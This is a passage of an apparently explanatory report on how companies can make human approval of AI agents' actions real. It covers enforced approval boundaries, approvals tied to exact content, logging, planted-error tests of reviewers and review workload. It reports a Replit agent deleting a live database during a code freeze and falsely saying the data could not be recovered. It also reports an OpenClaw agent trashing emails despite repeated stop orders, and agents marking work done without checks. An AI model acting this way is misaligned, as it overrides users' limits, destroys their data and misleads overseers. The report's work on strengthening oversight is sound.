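For the deletion, the software could list the things that should accompany any large change and mark any that are missing, such as "Backup from today: none found." This doesn't rely on the agent to notice what it forgot. Having a second agent look for gaps is less reliable. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, describes engineers who had agents read pull requests and then checked the agents' findings. A person who works this way may miss the same problems the agent missed.

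### What the agent buried

A complete display can also hide the deletion. If the agent proposes 40 changes and the deletion is number 27, between a renamed column and a corrected typo, the account manager may never reach it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 42 of the 158 people who found AI's pull requests harder to approve mentioned their scope or volume. Software can reduce the problem by listing at the top any change that is irreversible, touches live data, or falls outside the original request, and by never folding these changes into a group.

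This is harder when the important item is a choice the agent made somewhere in a long task. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* describes a system for finding such choices. Software that doesn't call a model splits the record of the task into pieces and keeps the location of each one. It groups what the user asked for, what the agent did and what came back, and sorts the groups by task. A model then reads the sorted groups and lists the decisions the user should check, with links to the evidence. The model can still misread an event, but the user can open the original record.

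The researchers tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had decided alone. Given the plain record, the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. Given the arranged record, they did so in 37% to 61%, and every model improved. On the plain records, the average for three of the models fell from 67% for the shortest third to 42% for the longest third, where the arrangement added about 11 percentage points.

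In a second experiment, the researchers planted changes that the code's existing tests didn't catch, such as replacing an exact comparison of answers with a looser one. The arrangement raised one model's score for locating the changed code from 0.56 to 0.71, but no model's score for understanding the change rose by more than 0.05.

The researchers also added the system to Codex for five research tasks based on documented problems. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the system and in none without it. In one task, a connection to an outside service had seemed to work only because the software was reusing a stored reply. Five selected cases can't show how often the system would help in ordinary work, and even at its best on the real sessions, the system missed the evidence in about four out of ten.

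### Confident wording

Agents often report success more firmly than the record supports. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined records of 45 real coding sessions. Agents had marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing code, and for 186 (57.8%) the record contained no test or other check between the edit and the claim. The work may have been fine, but the agents had no fresh evidence that it was.

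Khan and Kumar K S treat each report from an agent as a claim until something independent confirms it. A display can follow the same rule by replacing "Done, all working" with "Edited at 14:10. Last test run at 13:52, before the edit." It should also show a change as made only after confirmation. In the same sessions, 40 of the 3,548 file changes that agents requested never succeeded, and a display built from the requests alone would have listed them as made.

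Fluent explanations can also distract reviewers from the choice they have to make. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) observes that assistants often explain what their code does without explaining why the solution fits the project or what alternatives they considered. For the deletion, the agent should have to name at least one alternative, such as moving old customers to an archive table.

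### The review bundle

People who run computer networks have a format that collects most of this evidence in one place. Bilal and colleagues argue that a reviewer should receive a fixed bundle that others can later score, archive and replay, not a chat transcript. The bundle has six parts, shown here for the deletion:

| Part | For the 4,312 customers |
|---|---|
| Change | The exact command, with the table, condition and row count |
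| Preconditions | A backup from today exists, and nobody else is changing the table |
| Checks | Trial on a copy: 9,106 invoices and 212 paying customers also affected |
| Staged rollout | Remove 50 customers first, then wait a day |
| Rollback | Restore the backup if a customer reports a missing account |
| Evidence | Links to the command, the trial's output and the backup record |

If there were a rule against deleting paying customers, this proposal would fail its checks and go back to the agent before the account manager saw it. The agent could then exclude those customers or propose an archive instead. Bilal and colleagues also want each piece of evidence to be labelled with its source, age and level of trust, because an out-of-date instruction can be worse than none. The company's written policy on keeping invoices should count for more than an old chat message in which someone said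 nobody needs them.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) adds that the proposal should state what must be true after the change, and that failing to meet this condition should trigger the rollback. A success message from the software isn't enough, because the database might report "4,312 rows deleted" while the search page is as slow as before. The company would then have lost the records without fixing the problem.

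Bilal and colleagues present the bundle as a design template and note that it doesn't guarantee a good approval. The reviewer still has to read it, and for a corrected typo, the six parts would take longer to read than the change. A company might therefore require the full bundle only when an action touches live data or can't be undone.

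## Making the system wait for approval

Even an accurate display doesn't protect the user if the agent can act before the reviewer answers. An *instructed boundary* tells the agent to wait, with a sentence such as "don't send anything until I approve it", which the model weighs along with everything else it has read. An *enforced boundary* is a block in ordinary software that holds whatever the model decides. For example, the billing agent might have the password to the company's mail account and be told to save drafts only, which is an instructed boundary. The boundary is enforced if the mail server rejects any attempt by the agent's account to send.

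Models usually follow such orders, so the two arrangements can look identical for weeks. The difference appeared in two well-documented incidents.

### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had ordered a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

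The freeze depended only on Lemkin's instructions to the agent. SaaStr lists eleven warnings in capital letters and adds that Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Lemkin's team also hadn't realised that the test and live versions of the app shared a database. Because of this, the agent's everyday testing rights were enough to delete live data.

The agent then claimed that nobody could restore the data. That was false, and Lemkin recovered it.

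Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate databases for development and live use, better recovery and a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. The separation is the stronger measure because, according to Replit, its agent now can't modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. When the user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy, and applies the changes only after approval. These protections cover the database that Replit manages, so a company that keeps live data elsewhere has to restrict the agent's access there too.

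### An instruction lost from an inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post quoted by Willison (2026). The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary because the model can't take in more text. The summary left out her instruction to wait.

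The agent began trashing emails. Screenshots show Yue ordering it three times in three minutes to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* (Landymore) quotes the agent later admitting that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval.

Yue's instruction existed only in the chat, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent later said it would save the instruction as a permanent rule in a file that survives compaction. That makes the rule harder to lose, but it still relies on the model to obey, as did her orders to stop. A stop control should end the program directly and be available wherever the user gives instructions.

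Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the incident with a different model and 100 simulated sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue, without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the rule. Even with the rule restated in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

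Keeping the rule helped more in other tests. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that five models never broke their limits while the limits stayed in context, even after compaction, but broke them much more often once a summary left them out. Wang and colleagues also had a small model collect users' standing rules in a separate list and attach it to each summary. Models then chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of two-choice questions, compared with about 54% without the list. Such a list suits rules that software can't check, such as "don't mention the renewal", but a failure rate of 4% to 7% is far too high for deleting emails.

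### Taking away the means to act

The builder can enforce the wait at four points, starting with planning.

**Plan mode should withhold write tools.** The list of tools available to the agent should enforce this limit, as it does for OpenDev's read-only planner. Bui describes written rules as the outermost of five safety layers. The other four are software: tool lists, an approval system, checks inside each tool, and user-written programs that can block an action before it runs. The limits should also cover shell commands, which Build's plan mode does not restrict, and should still apply when the mode changes. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a rule forbidding an action still applies after the user turns off permission prompts.

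**Separate accounts for preparing and applying changes can enforce approval.** The billing agent's account can read invoices and write to a copy of the database. A different account can issue credit notes, and only the program that checks approvals has that account's password. This fails if the agent runs on the programmer's laptop and can read the file where the password is stored.

Code-hosting sites can be set to reject any change to the main branch that hasn't gone through a pull request with the required approval. The agent needs its own login, without permission to change that setting. If it shares the programmer's login, the site can't tell them apart, and the agent can approve whatever the programmer can.

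**The person keeps the right to send.** The agent saves a draft, and the account manager sends it from their own login. Some mail services bundle permission to write drafts with permission to send them. In that case, the builder can connect the agent to the mailbox through a small program that offers only "save draft". Read-only access would have protected Yue in the same way, because an agent that lost her instruction could at worst have suggested the wrong emails.

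The system also needs a safe default for when no decision arrives. OpenClaw treats a request that nobody answers in time as a refusal, according to an older copy of its documentation. Claude Code likewise blocks an action if its automatic reviewer on the server doesn't return a decision.

### Approved on Monday, altered on Tuesday

An enforced wait can still let through something the reviewer never approved. Suppose the agent writes a script that reads a list of 4,000 credits of $20 each and issues them. The programmer checks both files on Monday and approves the script, which will run on Wednesday. On Tuesday, any of these things might happen:

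| Change on Tuesday | What the system must compare to notice |
|---|---|
| The agent edits the script so that it also emails each customer | The script's exact content |
| A nightly job rebuilds the list, which now has 4,600 credits | The content of every file the script reads |
| Support staff refund 30 of the customers by hand | The current state of the customers' accounts |

If the system recorded only that the programmer said yes, all three would go through on Wednesday.

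The basic remedy is to tie the approval to exact content. Software can record a file's *digest*, a short code that changes whenever the content changes, at approval and check it again just before the run. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact command and folder, and also tries to tie it to one script file. If that file changes before the run, OpenClaw refuses to run it. This would catch Tuesday's edit to the script but could miss the new list.

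That gap is common in ordinary software projects. In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) examined 5,251 saved changes in 20 public projects. Of the 542 that altered something an approved run would read, 296 (55%) left the approved file untouched. None of them was an attack. In a demonstration on one project, Hossen edited one line of a settings file, which cut the human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file did not detect the edit.

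For a single run, the simplest approach is to approve a snapshot of the whole project and run exactly that snapshot. A standing permission can't work this way because the project keeps changing. Hossen's alternative ties the permission to every file the run reads, which would mean asking for approval again after about one change in ten.

Listing those files is harder than computing the digest. Hossen asked two coding agents to do it, and they covered every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs. Two of the three incomplete lists were for cloud infrastructure deployments and left out all the files describing what to create. The software should therefore take the list from the deployment tool and treat the agent's version as a suggestion.

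Neither a digest nor a snapshot would reveal the 30 refunds, because no file changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment that someone approves just before the company blocks the vendor. The payment request is the same, but the reason for approving it no longer holds. The paper's software, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the task and an expiry time, and rejects the action if the state has changed or the time has run out. The builder has to decide which facts count as part of that state. For the credits, the script could skip any customer who has had a refund since Monday.

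The system should wait until the last possible moment to compare the action with what the user approved. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a malicious web page that shows one recipient until the user clicks "approve", then substitutes another as the payment goes out. The proposed defence records the approved recipient and amount and compares them with the request leaving the browser. If they differ, it stops the payment and asks for approval again.

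Letting approvals expire helps catch changes that nobody thought to check for. Approval for a payment might last a few hours, and approval for a help page correction a few weeks. When the system asks again, it should point out what has changed since the last approval, because a programmer may otherwise approve a familiar script from memory.

### Retries that apply a change twice

A valid approval can also take effect twice. Suppose the billing program asks a payment company to refund a customer and the reply gets lost. The program can't tell whether the refund went through. If it tries again, the customer may get the money twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing.

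EffectMatch marks an approval as used before it sends anything, so a second attempt has no valid approval. When Zhang and colleagues removed this check, all 20 repeated requests in their test took effect a second time. But a crash between marking and sending leaves the work undone, and a person has to approve it again.

Some services also accept an *idempotency key*, a unique number sent with each request. If the same number arrives again, the service treats the request as a retry and doesn't repeat the payment.

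Repeating a change is sometimes harmless. Zhang and colleagues repeated a write in 36 runs across twelve simulated business tasks, and only 9 of those runs ended with a wrong result. Marking a paid invoice as paid again changes nothing, but adding a $20 credit twice gives the customer $40. Where possible, the agent should propose the final value ("set the credit to $20") instead of a change to it ("add $20").

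A reply reporting success can also omit side effects, such as an automatic email to the customer. With databases that allow it, EffectMatch makes the change without finalizing it, lists what actually changed, and cancels everything if the list differs from what the person approved. In tests on three database tasks, ordinary execution saved all 27 wrong results, while EffectMatch saved none of them and still saved every correct one.

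When the outcome is uncertain, anything that depends on it should wait, including the email telling the customer about the refund. This caution can block work even when the result is correct. In 90 runs, the researchers stopped the program after it had saved a correct result but before it had recorded doing so, and the follow-up work stayed blocked every time.

### What to log

After the deletion of Yue's emails, the researcher Kate Crawford warned of "accountability laundering", in which a company blames the algorithm, as Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports. Crawford wants an audit that reveals what went wrong and who is responsible. For a system of proposals, that takes more than a basic record of the proposal, the decision and the outcome. The log should also include:

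- the proposal's digest, and what the reviewer's screen showed
- which agent prepared the proposal, and for which task
- until when the approval was valid
- every retry, and the result that the target system confirmed
- requests that expired without an answer

All of these should share one identifier, so that an investigator can trace a wrong refund back to its approval. If a standing permission or an automatic reviewer let the action through, the log should identify it and the person who set it up, rather than attribute the decision to the user. The agent should also have its own login, because if it uses the programmer's, its merges will be recorded as the programmer's.

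The program that applies the changes should write this log, not the agent, and store it where the agent's account can't edit it. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover his data, and he would have lost it if he had believed the agent.

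## Testing whether people really review

A good log shows who approved a proposal, when, and what was on the screen, but it can't show whether that person read it. Many teams use the approval rate instead, which is easy to calculate but nearly useless for telling whether people read what they approve.

### Why an approval rate proves little

If one in 200 of the billing agent's proposals is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all proposals, and someone who clicks yes without looking approves 100%. Over 1,000 proposals, the difference is five refusals. As with Claude Code's 97% approval rate, a few random refusals could erase even that difference.

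The approval rate also changes for reasons unrelated to how carefully people review. If the agent improves until only one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer's approval rate rises to 99.9%.

The useful figures are the share of bad proposals that the reviewer catches (the catch rate) and the share of good proposals that the reviewer refuses. Calculating either requires knowing which proposals were bad.

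### Time, edits and harm found later

The easiest evidence to collect is the time a reviewer spends compared with the length of the proposal. *For the record* found that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note, so a signature after 20 seconds is a reason to ask whether the clinician reviewed it. A long time is much weaker evidence of review, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

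Longer reviews tend to be better. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the visible checks. People fixed 28 of 71 defects (39%). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. People who fixed the defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading. Typing speed, mouse movement and heart rate didn't distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

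A fall in review time is harder to interpret. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds per exam. The radiologists became 7% less sensitive to cancers, but they also raised fewer false alarms. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check a web-browsing agent's work. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Review time is therefore best used to flag approvals that were too fast for anyone to have read the proposal.

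Edits are another clue to whether people review drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that studies of drafted patient messages commonly count how much of a draft the clinician changed. An unedited draft may simply have been good, so the measure is more informative when the draft is known to contain an error. Biro and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with primary care doctors. According to Epocrates, the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. Together, these figures imply that the doctors edited between a fifth and a third of the erroneous drafts but left the error in. An account manager can likewise rewrite the greeting of a drafted email and miss an incorrect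 refund.

Harm found after approval matters most, but it is discovered late and only in part. Suppose ten of the billing agent's emails are harmful, the reviewer stops four, and customers complain about two of the six that go out. The company would calculate a catch rate of 67% (four of six), when the true rate is 40% (four of ten). Customers who are refunded too much seldom report it. The cases that do surface are still worth collecting because they show what real errors look like.

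### What reviewers report

When asked how carefully they review, people give flattering and rather vague answers. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 126 staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who used AI for documents at least weekly, mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries, said they checked an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line. Thirty-six of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care.

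Users who trusted the tools more reported checking less. Those who had encountered a serious error reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the rest, but this may be because people who check more also find more errors. The survey doesn't show whether a clinician who checks less is skipping low-risk documents or has stopped paying attention. The 70% figure is the share of outputs checked, so someone who spots half the errors in the drafts they read would stop only 35% of errors.

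Reviewers' confidence is also a poor sign of how well they reviewed. Participants in the Python experiment rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared each rating with that person's usual ratings. A team may therefore learn more by asking "did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" than by asking "are you sure?"

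Interviews can at least reveal what people do instead of reading. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. It identifies four shortcuts, and each one leaves room for a particular kind of error:

| What the developer relies on | What this assumes | An error that would get through |
|---|---|---|
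| The agent's plan | The agent did what it planned | A $2,000 credit under the step "issue credit notes" |
| Passing tests | The tests cover what matters | Code and a test based on the same misreading of the contract |
| A quick look at the output and summary | Faults are visible at a glance | One changed number in a long diff |
| The agent's knowledge of an unfamiliar field | The agent knows better | A fault that only someone who knows the field would recognise |

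One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another ran the same request through two agents and felt safer when they agreed. But a developer working on part of a larger system read every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Several developers accepted less scrutiny for prototypes.

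The Python experiment shows how the second shortcut fails. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds but passed the visible checks. A reviewer could find the fault by reading the code or by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Across all the tasks with silent defects, people checked beyond the compulsory test in 65 of 71 cases. In 23 of those 65, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In another five, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.

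### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

These indirect measures cannot replace giving reviewers a bad proposal and seeing what they do. Anthropic published the largest such test in August 2026, as part of its case for letting an automatic classifier replace most permission prompts in Claude Code.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, which ran in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

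The testers caught the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so adding them as a second check after the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

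Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts in general, so 5% is close to no detection. Habituation would explain the decline, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through faster from the start.

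The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people whose own files are at risk might look harder. The 13.6% catch rate is therefore probably too low for ordinary users, but they would have to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. In other ways the task was easier than real life, because the command was clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated.

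Planting one command per person also doesn't measure how any individual performs over time. With so many testers, the average is precise (roughly 12% to 16%), but only for this kind of tester and command.

The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic sells the product, built the classifier, and published the result to support a change it had already decided on, which is a reason to want an independent repeat, particularly of the 89%. The figure for people is less affected, because a test designed to suit the classifier wouldn't by itself make people approve a clearly dangerous command.

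So another company shouldn't use 13.6% in its own calculations. The experiment gives strong evidence that prompts that interrupt other work are a weak safeguard. A rate that low would be below the 25% at which reviewing the billing agent's emails paid for itself. The experiment didn't test people reading a finished diff or a plan, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

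### Attentive reviewers also follow bad advice

Habituation can't explain every miss. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

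| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers had to give their own rating for every image, so they couldn't just click through, but the bad suggestions still made their ratings less accurate.

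Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the AI system was simulated, that its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment therefore shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how large the effect would be in a hospital. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians did about as badly when researchers attributed the same wrong advice to a human expert instead of an AI.

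Expertise helps reviewers to varying degrees. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers gave the "unremarkable" rating 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers gave it 63.3% of the time either way. In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Companies should therefore choose reviewers who know the subject, even if they rarely use agents.

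Reviewers can also be misled by what the machine leaves out. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. If the billing agent lists the invoices it flags as wrong, the account manager may stop looking at the others.

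### How a team can run its own test

A team can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some among ordinary proposals. For example, the company could plant 40 errors among 2,000 of the billing agent's proposals over several weeks.

The errors should resemble real ones: a refund to the wrong customer, a deadline cut from 60 days to 30, a code fix whose test repeats the same mistake, a list of incorrect invoices that leaves one out. They should also vary in difficulty. In the Python experiment, the share of people who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a team that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how well its people review.

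The planted proposals must never take effect. The program that applies changes can keep a list of their digests and refuse to apply any proposal on it, even after approval. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not when, and the system should tell them a proposal was planted as soon as they have decided on it. The team should also count how many good proposals reviewers refuse, since a reviewer could catch every error by refusing everything.

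Suppose the reviewers catch 22 of the 40 planted errors, or 55%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 40% to 70%. The whole interval is above the 25% break-even rate, so review is worth its cost at the earlier prices. But if the team then redesigns the screen and reviewers catch 28 of the next 40, or 70%, the improvement could still be chance. Planting 160 errors instead of 40 would halve the width of the interval.

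The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. If the reviewers stopped six real errors during the same weeks, and they catch 55% of errors, there were probably about 11 in all, and five took effect. The ends of the interval give a total of between 9 and 15, before allowing for chance variation in the number caught. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

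The test measures the team and shouldn't be used to rank its members. With five reviewers, each would see only eight planted errors, too few to compare individuals reliably. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 baggage screeners at one European airport over four years. About 100 images per screener gave a reliable enough first indication of performance. Decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, required an average of 214 or more.

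### What raises attention

Those planted images are also meant to keep screeners alert. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that real bombs and guns rarely turn up in hand luggage, that people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and that screeners otherwise get little feedback. Many airports therefore project pictures of weapons onto the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4%. When a screener presses a button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted.

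There is good evidence that this measures skill. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But they caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones, so a screener who scores 90% on planted images may find fewer than 90% of real weapons.

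The evidence that planted images improve skill is weaker. Screeners caught more of them over the four years, but they may have come to recognise the pictures, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them every year. The study also had no comparison group working without planted images. A software team that reuses the same 40 errors would also have trouble telling whether its reviewers had become more skilled or had come to recognise the errors.

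When airport screeners find a planted weapon, they have to examine the same bag again without it, because the bag may also contain a real one. A programmer who finds a planted error in a pull request should likewise review the rest of it.

Feedback may help by itself. After the first three Python tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Everyone received the feedback, though, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

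A visible failure seems to make people review more carefully only for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is at most weak evidence for spreading planted errors over the year instead of running one annual test.

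Training people about AI doesn't guarantee that they will catch its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received AI suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

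In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment tested none of these measures. Requiring a written reason slows decisions down but has better support, from the student experiment by Tao and colleagues.

Shorter sittings are another option. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed positions after about 20 minutes, whereas some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared. The airport study didn't test the effect of rotation, but a team could test shorter sittings with its own reviewers by limiting the length of each sitting and comparing how many planted errors they catch near the beginning and near the end.

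## Estimating the review load

Shorter sittings work only if the company has enough reviewers for the day's proposals. The *review load* is the reviewer time needed for a stream of proposals. A first estimate is the number of proposals per day times the minutes per review, which can be compared with the hours reviewers have.

### A queue that grows by 32 a day

Suppose the company runs 12 coding agents, and each opens six pull requests a day. At 15 minutes per review, the 72 pull requests need 18 hours. Five reviewers with two hours a day each have 10 hours in total, enough for 40 reviews, so the queue grows by 32 a day. After 20 working days, 640 pull requests are waiting, which would take the team 16 days to clear even if the agents opened no more.

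*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the general rule that each day's backlog is the previous day's backlog plus the new work minus the team's capacity, and never less than zero. If new work exceeds capacity on average, the backlog grows without limit.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Hours needed | Hours available | Queue growth per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 32 |
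| Each reviewer has 3 hours a week | 18 | 3 | 60 |
| Each review takes 30 minutes | 36 | 10 | 52 |
| Each review takes 8 minutes | 9.6 | 10 | 0 |
| The company runs 6 agents | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The second row may be the most realistic. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), 100 developers reported a median of about three hours of code review a week. Two hours a day is more than three times that.

The fourth row shows that a queue can disappear for a bad reason, such as reviewers cutting each review from 15 minutes to 8. The backlog figures would look the same if the company had hired four more reviewers instead.

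### Waiting and rework

Six agents fit within the team's 10 hours, but only just, and waits grow quickly as a team approaches its limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × s

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, s is the average time the team takes to complete one review, and v measures how much review times vary. Five reviewers who supply a total of 10 hours over an eight-hour day complete a review every 12 minutes on average, so s is 12 minutes. If the standard deviation of review times equals their average, v is 1.

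| Agents | Pull requests a day | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 60% | 18 minutes |
| 5 | 30 | 75% | 36 minutes |
| 6 | 36 | 90% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 7 | 42 | 105% | Grows without limit |

Real waits would be longer, because the formula assumes that pull requests arrive at random and that the team is always available to review them. Agents that work overnight, for example, deliver all their pull requests at once.

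The estimate also leaves out the time spent on bad changes that pass review. Suppose one pull request in ten passes with a fault that later takes the same team an hour to deal with. Each pull request then takes 21 minutes of the team's time on average. Six agents would require 12.6 hours a day, so the team can support only four.

Occasional long repairs also make waits less predictable and can lengthen the queue even when the average task gets faster. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes 30 minutes to check, but 15% of tasks come back for repair, which raises the average to 51 minutes. Tasks then wait longer than before, unless the team was already at least about 76% busy doing everything by hand. The comparison also assumes the number of tasks stays the same, but agents usually increase it.

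Their model also predicts that reviewers check less as the queue grows, even if they never tire. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm an error could do will let more drafts through unchecked. In one calculation, the reviewer at first skips drafts with less than an 11% chance of error. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and the cutoff rises to 33%. These results are theoretical, but a company that set out to double its output saw something similar.

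### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied an unnamed, mid-sized maker of business software. (This is a different He from the one who tested people on flawed plans.) In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers its pull request history and AI usage logs but took no part in the analysis. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

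Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as the target. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The main estimate is that AI had increased output by 46% by then. The exact effect is uncertain because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI and other statistical methods gave smaller effects.

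Across the company, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. These are company-wide figures over time, with no comparison group, so other changes at the company may explain part of the trend.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
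| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were 310 at the end. The percentages imply that about 211 of these had some human review, up from 89, but the number with no human review rose from about 11 to 99.

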